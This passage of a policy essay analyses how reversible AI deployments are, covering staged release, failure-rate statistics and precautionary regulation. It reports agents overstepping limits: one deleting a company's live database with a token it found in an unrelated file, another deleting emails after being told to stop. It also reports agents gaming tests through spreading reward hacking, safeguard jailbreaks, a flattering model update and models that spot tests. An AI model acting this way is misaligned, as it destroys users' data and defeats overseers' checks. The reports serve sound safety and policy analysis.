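On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Its founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane). The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too.

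*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an agent's action completely: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants to restore it can do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. PocketOS met none of them. The newest backup it could reach was three months old. Railway had another copy but, more than thirty hours later, still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. By then, people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

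Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The recovery ended the crisis but could not undo a weekend of emergency work. Other owners may have been less fortunate. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished television season that could not air.

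According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The interface for other programs, which the agent used, deleted it at once. Within days Railway had added the delay there too. The same act can therefore be easy or hard to undo depending on how the system around it is built, and improving that system sometimes takes little effort.

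Undoing an action can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever a colleague had added since the agent's edit. To avoid this, the software has to detect the later changes and either merge them or ask a person what to do.

Payments are harder to undo because a refund compensates people without restoring their position. A tenant whose rent goes to the wrong account may get the money back ten days later, after the landlord has charged a late fee. Disclosure is harder still, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in the least reversible of their five classes. They rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 whose effects might need undoing, they put 115 in that class. These ratings are only drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance,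 he agreed with only 75 and rated most of the others harder to undo.

### A running system

People can always clear an agent's working text and restart the agent, but as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, they can only partly undo its effects on the outside world. Likewise, a developer who withdraws a faulty model can only partly undo what the model has already done.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its formal tests looked good and trial users liked it. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions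 that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

By Collingridge's criteria, OpenAI did well on discovery and speed. It had kept the old version, it controlled every copy of the new one, and ordinary users could see the fault. But a fault that affected one benefit claim in ten thousand might go unnoticed for months. Restoring the old model did nothing for anyone who had already acted on bad advice. This problem would be worse with an agent, because a faulty one might make thousands of payments before the developer restored the earlier model, and somebody would have to trace each payment individually.

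### A released model

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers it controlled, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than three million downloads a month from one site. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but nobody has a reliable way to disable the copies people already have. Users can also train the safeguards out of a copy and share the result.

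Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never take published weights back. If a published model needs a repair, the repair works only if the people running copies choose to install it. The framework therefore recommends acting at lower levels of dangerous capability when a developer plans to publish the weights. It comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that has published models of its own, so the recommendation reflects more than the interests of competitors who keep their weights secret.

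Holding back the weights of a very capable model therefore has option value, provided the developer learns something in the meantime, such as how easily users can remove its safeguards. But it denies people the benefits of open weights, which let outside researchers examine a model directly and let a hospital use it without sending patients' records to another company.

Open weights also let users reverse some decisions. A ministry with its own copy of a model can keep running an old version, or return to it, even if the developer changes or withdraws the model. With a closed model, the developer decides which versions remain available. Publishing the weights transfers that choice to users, which is worthwhile if the model can do little harm but not if it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

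### An organisation's dependence

Some of Crane's customers could not operate without PocketOS's software. When the database disappeared, he spent a day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. They could do this because other records existed and people knew how to use them. A firm that had handed all this work to agents might have lacked both, even if it could cancel the contract quickly.

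*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares three choices for a firm: deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. The firm cannot recover the cost of full deployment. A pilot costs less, and the firm learns how to use the technology before deciding whether to deploy it fully. If the firm waits, it keeps its money but learns nothing about using AI in its own work.

The paper also repeats a warning from earlier management research that not every later decision is a real option. To have one, a firm needs a credible right to choose, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision to make when the time comes. A pilot can easily fail the last condition. If a ministry lays off its caseworkers during a one-year trial, it has little left to decide at the end, however carefully it wrote the evaluation.

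A ministry could find out how much it depends on AI agents by having staff process a sample of claims without them every month and recording how long it takes. This would cost money, but it would also keep staff in practice before the agents became entrenched.

### A law

A parliament can repeal a law, but repeal changes only what happens afterwards. Lifting a ban on medical agents does not help patients who went without treatment while it was in force. Withdrawing permission for agents to read medical records does not make a leaked record private again.

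An institution can stop operating even if the law that created it stays in force. The US Office of Technology Assessment has had no staff since 1995, although the Act that established it is still law.

Still, it is easier to reverse a restriction on something irreversible than to reverse the effects of allowing it. A parliament that stops a developer from publishing a model's weights can change its mind next year, but it can't recall weights that have already been published. This is a reason to be stricter about releasing very dangerous models than about agents that answer questions on parking permits, where a mistake in either direction is easy to correct. The restriction may still last too long if firms that have paid to comply defend it, which is one argument for giving it an expiry date.

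### When small steps add up

Genus and Stirling note that small changes can have large cumulative effects. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* describes how this can happen within one task. An agent is looking for an old email. The search fails, so the agent changes its program. The new version needs missing software, so the agent installs it, which causes a conflict with something else. Eventually the agent may reinstall the whole system. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, but nobody would have approved the reinstall at the start.

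Organisations can drift in the same way. A ministry might let agents draft letters, then check forms, then reject incomplete claims. It could reverse each change within a week. But the ministry doesn't replace caseworkers as they retire, so after three years it can still undo the latest change but no longer has the staff to undo all three.

The same problem arises when governments judge each open-weight model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a large one. Even if every developer is right that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the public may end up facing a level of risk that no government would have allowed in a single step.

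This objection is decisive against any policy that compares each step only with the previous one. It would be better to compare each step with a fixed date, so the ministry could estimate every year what it would cost to return to the arrangements it had before it used agents. If that cost keeps rising, the ministry is making a permanent commitment that no one has decided to make.

### Who notices, and who can act?

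Some mistakes are easy to reverse technically but last for years because the people they harm do not know about them. The Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an automated system that Idaho used to set budgets for people on Medicaid, the public health programme for Americans with low incomes. The system cut some budgets by up to 35 per cent. Idaho had not told recipients it was using the system, and when they asked how it worked, officials called the formula a trade secret. A federal court made the state hand over the formula and, in 2016, struck the system down.

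The system was not an AI agent, but the minister's agents could cause the same problem. Idaho could have switched the system off at any time, but recipients had to discover that it existed, obtain the formula, and persuade a judge, which few people can do when they have just lost part of their income.

Even the person in charge of an agent may be unable to control it. United Nations University also describes a security researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting emails from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The model processes an instruction in the conversation as more text, and may not follow it. Cutting off the agent's access to the inbox stops the deletions even if the model ignores instructions, so an organisation should decide in advance who can cut off access and what evidence would be enough for them to act.

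### Delay has victims too

In the worked example, waiting gives up a benefit of 10 in the first period, and four times out of five the agents would have been harmless. Suppose the 10 represents the benefit to claimants of being paid in two days instead of ten weeks. Some may be evicted while they wait. Approving the agents later won't give evicted claimants their homes back, so a decision to delay can also be irreversible.

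In a related criticism of Collingridge, Croy argues that a less flexible approach may be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy also argues that nobody can estimate the cost of flexibility early in a technology's life, which leaves Collingridge's readers with no way to decide how much flexibility to seek. Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without predicting how the world will respond to it.

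That may be true of how flexible a system is, but Croy is right that the value of flexibility depends on conditions outside the system. In the example, paying 1 for reversibility is a waste if the chance of harm is below one in sixty. His point about cost is much weaker for single actions, since Railway could work out what a 48-hour delay on deletions would involve, and added one almost immediately. It is stronger for organisations, because nobody knows what it will cost a ministry to still be able to work without agents in ten years.

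Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's, because it says only that some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct. The minister could apply this within a single programme by letting agents approve straightforward claims and leaving every rejection to a caseworker. Most claimants would get their money sooner. The ministry might recover some of the money it paid out by mistake, whereas a family whose claim was wrongly rejected could lose its home. The ministry would still have to recover the money carefully, because a sudden demand for repayment can also force a poor family out of its home.

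## What can staged deployment reveal, and what does it miss?

Staged deployment means releasing a system to more users, or with more powers, in steps that each depend on evidence from the last. For example, a minister who lets agents approve straightforward benefit claims could start with one office, have caseworkers check every approval, and add more offices if the results are good.

A small first stage limits how many people a mistake can hurt. Before it begins, the ministry should write down what it needs to observe and what it will do in each case. For example, it might expand the scheme if caseworkers overturn fewer than one approval in 200, keep it the same size if they overturn more, and withdraw the agents if money ever goes to a stranger. If the ministry sets these thresholds afterwards, it will be tempted to accept whatever error rate it finds, especially if it has already announced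 the next stage.

### How drug trials do it

Drug regulators have worked in stages for decades. In phase 1, researchers give a new drug to 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients and gives the first real evidence on whether the drug works. In phase 3, researchers compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. If the regulator approves the drug, doctors continue to report side effects.

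A small first stage protects people only if there is time to learn from it. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure. Symptoms began within about 90 minutes, so waiting two hours after the first dose would probably have spared the other five men.

Even a large trial can miss rare harm. In 1998, American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus called rotavirus, after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. Five of them developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few to rule out chance. Doctors reported more cases once the vaccine was in general use, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. Researchers later estimated the risk at roughly one in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each.

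Agents are harder to test in this way than drugs. A drug keeps the same ingredients after approval, but an agent changes whenever its developer updates the model or a customer connects another tool. If a ministry switches to a new model in its third stage, it is partly back at the first stage. Apart from antibiotics and vaccines, drugs affect only the patients who take them, whereas agents read one another's messages and copy one another's work. Unlike drugs, models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested.

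Staged releases of AI also usually lack the comparison group that makes phase 3 trials informative. The ministry could create one fairly easily by randomly assigning claims to agents or caseworkers and checking both sets of decisions.

### Three thousand tasks without a failure

Suppose the ministry's agents handle 3,000 claims and caseworkers find no serious failure. If each task has the same chance *p* of failing, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean trial 5 per cent of the time comes from

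(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. For 3,000 tasks, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

The true failure rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trial cannot show that. An agent in general use might do ten million tasks a day, and at a rate of 0.1 per cent it would fail 10,000 times a day.

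| Tasks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows, at ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Ten thousand deleted databases a day would do far more harm than ten thousand misdirected kettles. For the worst failures, a developer would want the assurance in the last row, which requires 30 million tasks. That is three days of general use, so the developer could not gather that much evidence while the agent was still in a trial.

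Staged deployment also reveals only the failures that reviewers notice. If they catch half of them, 3,000 tasks with no recorded failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

### When failures come together

The rule of three is too optimistic if failures depend on one another, as they usually do. Suppose the 3,000 claims come from 30 offices, with 100 from each, and claims from the same office resemble one another. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the number of observations by

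1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of claims per office and *ρ* measures how alike the results within an office are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 3,000 claims are worth about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. If all the claims in an office succeed or fail together, the trial is worth 30 claims and the bound is 10 per cent. The correction is rough for such rare events. Worse, a trial without failures provides no way to estimate *ρ*, so the ministry has to guess it.

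Failures can also cluster in time. Copies of an agent share a model, so when a bank redesigns its payment page, thousands of them may fail on the same afternoon. A month-long trial in which no bank changed its page provides little evidence about such failures, however many payments the agents made.

The calculation does not work against attackers, because they search for a request that succeeds rather than picking requests at random. Once they find one, they can repeat it or sell it.

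### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also cause one another to fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions for each experiment beforehand.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, including a faulty one that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The results in this table come from several experiments with the same OpenAI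 model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The label had a large effect, but catching cheats was not enough to stop them. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw its verdicts still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped mainly when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82 per cent copied one already recorded as accepted.

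In the teams, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and nothing was labelled. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Copying may not explain the whole rise, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and another experiment showed that seeing honest teammates fail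 also encourages cheating. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

A small trial can reveal this problem, since teams of four and sixteen were enough to show the spread. Team size alone did not cause cheating. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. A trial that tests agents separately misses the effect, no matter how many agents it tests.

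A larger deployment is more likely to include an agent that starts cheating. If one agent in a thousand cheats unprompted, a trial team of 16 has less than a 2 per cent chance of including one. A network of 10,000 agents will almost certainly include several, and the others can then copy them.

Vaid's study is limited because most of the experiments used one model and a planted cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. That is encouraging, but it also means that a trial with one model may be weak evidence of how the next will behave.

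Google DeepMind saw a similar spread without planting anything. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems at 11:18 one morning, with a shared library that showed every successful proof to all of them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that one agent found it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by redefining a theorem's symbols. By 12:43 the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Some agents objected, but nobody was actively monitoring the channel for complaints. A deployment stage with monthly reviews would have been far too slow to stop this.

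It is less clear how strongly such behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where agents shared exploits on a message board, but notes that they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI popularised staged release for language models in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write realistic paragraphs. It worried that people would use the model to produce fake news. In February it published a version 8 per cent of the full size, followed by one about a quarter of the full size that spring, one half the full size in August, and the complete model on 5 November. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, as MIT Technology Review reported.

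OpenAI made all the decisions and set no numerical threshold. In August it said only that a partner's findings or malicious use of the half-size model could change its plan.

The delay produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three larger versions of the model scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse, but admitted that it could not know about every threat. Some misuse could have gone undetected because spammers rarely disclose which software they use.

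Because OpenAI published the weights at each stage, it could widen or pause the release but never withdraw it. By November other developers had released larger models, so holding back would have achieved little. OpenAI finished the process mainly to give others a complete example to learn from. The staged release was a reasonable way to learn about a model that could do limited harm, but it gives little indication of whether a company would hold back a valuable product if the evidence were bad.

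### Driverless cars in California

California's rules for driverless cars resemble a drug trial much more closely, because a regulator controls the stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer them commercially. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for each stage, and the state's utilities commission has separate rules for robotaxi services, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out.

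In August 2023 the commission let robotaxis operate throughout San Francisco at all hours. But the same month, the DMV halved the fleet of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) gives the earlier limit as 300 cars.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, dragging her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the legal grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so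 the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first stage.

Cruise spent three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to estimate how often a similar collision could happen. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) put the rate at once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate is below one every 10 million miles.

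California's current rules, which the DMV adopted in April 2026, require 50,000 miles at each testing phase for ordinary cars. Even at the higher of Cruise's estimated rates, the chance of seeing this failure in 50,000 miles is about 0.5 per cent. The mileage requirement can catch cars that often drive badly, but it would have been very unlikely to catch this fault. The DMV sensibly also requires manufacturers to submit a structured argument that their hardware, software and operations are safe, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026).

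The suspension also showed how much a regulator depends on the company it supervises. Cruise tried to show officials a video of the crash, but connection problems sometimes interrupted it, and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had dragged the woman. Fortune (2024) reported that the law firm Cruise hired to investigate criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. Staging kept the fleet small and gave the DMV the power to stop it within a day, but the DMV took three weeks to use that power, partly because Cruise had not told it about the dragging. The 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area or speed without suspending the company.

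### The Mythos releases

Anthropic's Mythos models went through more stages in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) explains that the model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Unlike a drug trial, this first stage was meant to give people time to fix flaws as well as to show what the model could do.

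By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and checking and repairing them had become the hard part. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that software makers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic refused to release details. If he was right, the first stage had revealed much about the model but had not yet protected many people.

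On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards were now strong enough. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but in Fable 5 separate AI systems detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model.

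Anthropic had some evidence for this. Outsiders had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Safeguards that look unfinished one week can also be ready the next. But the criterion Anthropic set in April was only that the safeguards should "reliably prevent misuse", so nobody outside the company could tell whether they had met a fixed standard or the standard had become easier to meet.

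The US government intervened three days after the release. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new safeguard that stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before.

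Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but others could check it. If it is correct, the government withdrew a product used by millions over a capability that older products also had. Anthropic and the government had never agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant action. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

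All this attention went to people misusing the model. Before the release, Anthropic's automated assessment had rated Mythos 5's own misaligned behaviour as low, similar to an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Seven weeks later, Mythos 5 attacked an uninvolved software project during UK AISI's test. Anthropic had learned a lot about finding software flaws from two months of staged access, but had not learned that the model might behave this way.

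By September, Anthropic had made Fable 5.1 generally available but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This division between users had begun to look permanent, which suggests that developers may never release the most dangerous abilities to everyone.

### Regulatory sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have, alone or with other states, at least one regulatory sandbox where firms can test AI products under supervision. The firm and the authority agree on a plan in advance, and the authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious danger that nobody can reduce. A firm that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still compensate anyone it harms. The authority then writes a report on the trial, which the firm can use to help show that it complies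 with the law.

The Act also allows some trials of high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. These trials can normally last six months and be extended once by another six. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which would be easier to ensure for the minister's agents when they approve something than when they reject it.

Most evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 and reported the next year that about 90 per cent of firms in the first group had moved towards a wider launch after testing. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering than comparable firms that had not.

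Those results don't show that customers were safer. Investors may have liked the firms because the regulator had helped them improve their products, or simply because a place in the sandbox looked like official approval. To measure safety, someone would have to compare complaints and losses among customers of firms that did and did not go through the sandbox.

A sandbox for agents would also need a different design. Regulators usually admit firms with separate products, but Vaid's results suggest putting several firms' agents together and watching what they copy from one another.

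### Who sets the criteria, and who can wait?

A drug company runs its own trials, but a regulator reviews the plan before they start and decides whether the results are good enough. In most AI releases, the developer plans the tests, runs them and judges the results. It knows the system best and can often act fastest, but it earns money by moving to the next stage. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o update that flattered users did well on the tests OpenAI had chosen.

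In late June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model, the government lifted the limits about two weeks later, and OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), OpenAI said that this was not its preferred way to release models and that the government had not finished writing the standards.

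Those standards are now mostly secret. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to some models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In August the White House said the framework was complete but did not publish it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

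Publishing the test questions could help attackers, and developers could train models to pass them. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish what result would lead it to delay a release. Unless it publishes that threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it treats two companies alike. Anthropic made a similar complaint in June, when it was cut off from its models' users. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a clear legal process based on technical facts.

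Competition makes it harder for a developer to wait, whoever sets the criteria. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A developer that holds its model back for a year may therefore lose customers without preventing attackers from getting the same ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released the model publicly less than three months after it considered all existing safeguards insufficient. This doesn't prove that competition rushed the decision, since Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

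The pressure can shorten a stage without eliminating it. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware. If testers work at the same pace, they can run only a third as many tasks in 30 days as in 90, so even if they see no failures, the highest failure rate they can't rule out is three times as high.

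## Which rules can governments adopt before the risks are measured?

Short trials cannot establish how often an agent will fail badly, but governments still have to decide what the developers and users of agents must do in the meantime. Governments can adopt some rules while knowing little about the danger, and these rules help them learn more about it. Other rules make sense only once somebody can say what counts as safe. The usual argument for acting before there is enough evidence is the precautionary principle, a term people use for two quite different ideas.

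### Two precautionary principles

The weak form of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this, partly because it leaves open which measures to adopt. A minister who accepts it still has to choose between a reporting duty, a licensing requirement and no new rule.

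Under the strong principle, the developer must show that a product is safe before anyone may use it. The Wingspread Statement, written by scientists, lawyers and campaigners in 1998, came close to this by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Drug approval works roughly this way, but drug companies have an accepted method for meeting the burden, and agent developers do not. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was probably low, yet found the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment. A government that took the strong principle literally would have to withdraw the most capable agents now in use.

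Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids action and inaction alike, because both carry risks. For example, nobody can show that it is safe either to release Anthropic's Mythos models or to withhold them, since without them attackers might be the first to find software flaws that the models would have found. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the dangers. They notice a vivid new hazard more readily than a benefit they miss out on.

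A defender of the principle could answer that only people who introduce something new have to prove anything. That would make the principle consistent, but it assumes that harm from delay matters less than harm from action. A claimant who loses her home while waiting for a caseworker would have good reason to reject that assumption.

The better reply is to reserve the strong principle for catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein accepts a version of this. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrowed three conditions from John Rawls for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad: nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Neil Manson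 had pointed out in 2002 that without this limit, someone can always imagine a catastrophe that the precaution itself would cause.

Daniel Steel proposed in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. A ban on publishing the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon probably passes this test, since the developer can still publish them later. A ban on all agents in hospitals is much harder to defend by this test, because patients could die whether or not hospitals use agents.

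Gardiner's condition about gains is the hardest to apply to AI. People who expect advanced AI to cure most diseases care much more about the gains lost to caution than people who expect modest improvements in office work, so the two groups can disagree about a ban even if they agree about the danger.

### What a rule requires and what it produces

The weak principle therefore applies to most decisions about agents, and it does not determine which rule to choose. The table compares eight instruments. The judgements in the last column are rough because much depends on how a legislature writes the law.

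| Instrument | What a government must know first | Information it produces | How easily a government can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Which events count | What went wrong | Easily |
| Registration | Who must register | Who uses which agents, and how many | Easily |
| Independent audit | What to check and who is competent to check it | Whether a developer keeps its promises | Fairly easily, though auditors may object |
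| Liability and insurance | Who should pay for which kinds of harm | Court records and claims data, often years later | Slowly, because contracts and court cases depend on it |
| Licensing | What counts as safe enough | Detailed evidence before use | With difficulty, because licence holders gain from it |
| Rule triggered by a stated capability | Which ability matters and how to test for it | Regular test results | Fairly easily, if a regulator can move the trigger |
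| Temporary ban | What to stop, and what to find out meanwhile | None by itself | It ends on a set date |
| Expiry clause | When to look again | None by itself | The rule lapses unless the legislature renews it |

Incident reporting requires the least advance knowledge of the risks. American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Investigators therefore hear about near misses as well as crashes. But governments cannot calculate a failure rate for AI agents from incident reports alone, because the reports do not show how many agents were running.

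Governments could have large users of AI agents register how many they run, for what purpose, and on which model. A medicines regulator would then know whether most of a country's pharmacies order through agents running on the same model. Registering every agent would be hopeless, since anyone can start one in minutes.

Auditors can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but they cannot certify that an agent is safe, because they have no better tests than anyone else.

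Liability requires little foresight from officials because courts assess harm after it occurs. A firm that expects to pay for its agents' mistakes has a reason to look for faults that no regulator has thought of, which is useful when the risks are unknown. The incentive is weaker for very large harms because a bankrupt firm cannot pay. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers normally want to know how likely a loss is. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover each nuclear plant for only $60 million. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress promised up to $500 million more in public money and capped the total that victims could claim.

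Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years and expected insurers to know more by then. It has since renewed the Act repeatedly, most recently until 2065. An expiry clause guarantees another vote, but legislators may renew a rule to benefit the industry that has grown used to it.

Licensing requires an authority to decide what is good enough before it grants permission. A compromise is a rule that applies once a model has a stated capability. For example, a parliament can require any developer whose model can take over a bank's network to secure the model against theft. It can pass this rule before such a model exists and without knowing the probability of an attack, but it needs a reliable test for the capability. Such a test is difficult to design because models may recognise when they are being tested.

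Lawmakers often use the amount of computing that went into training a model as a substitute for its risk, because computing is easier to measure. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's threshold is 10^26. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

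### Asilomar and the rules on recombinant DNA

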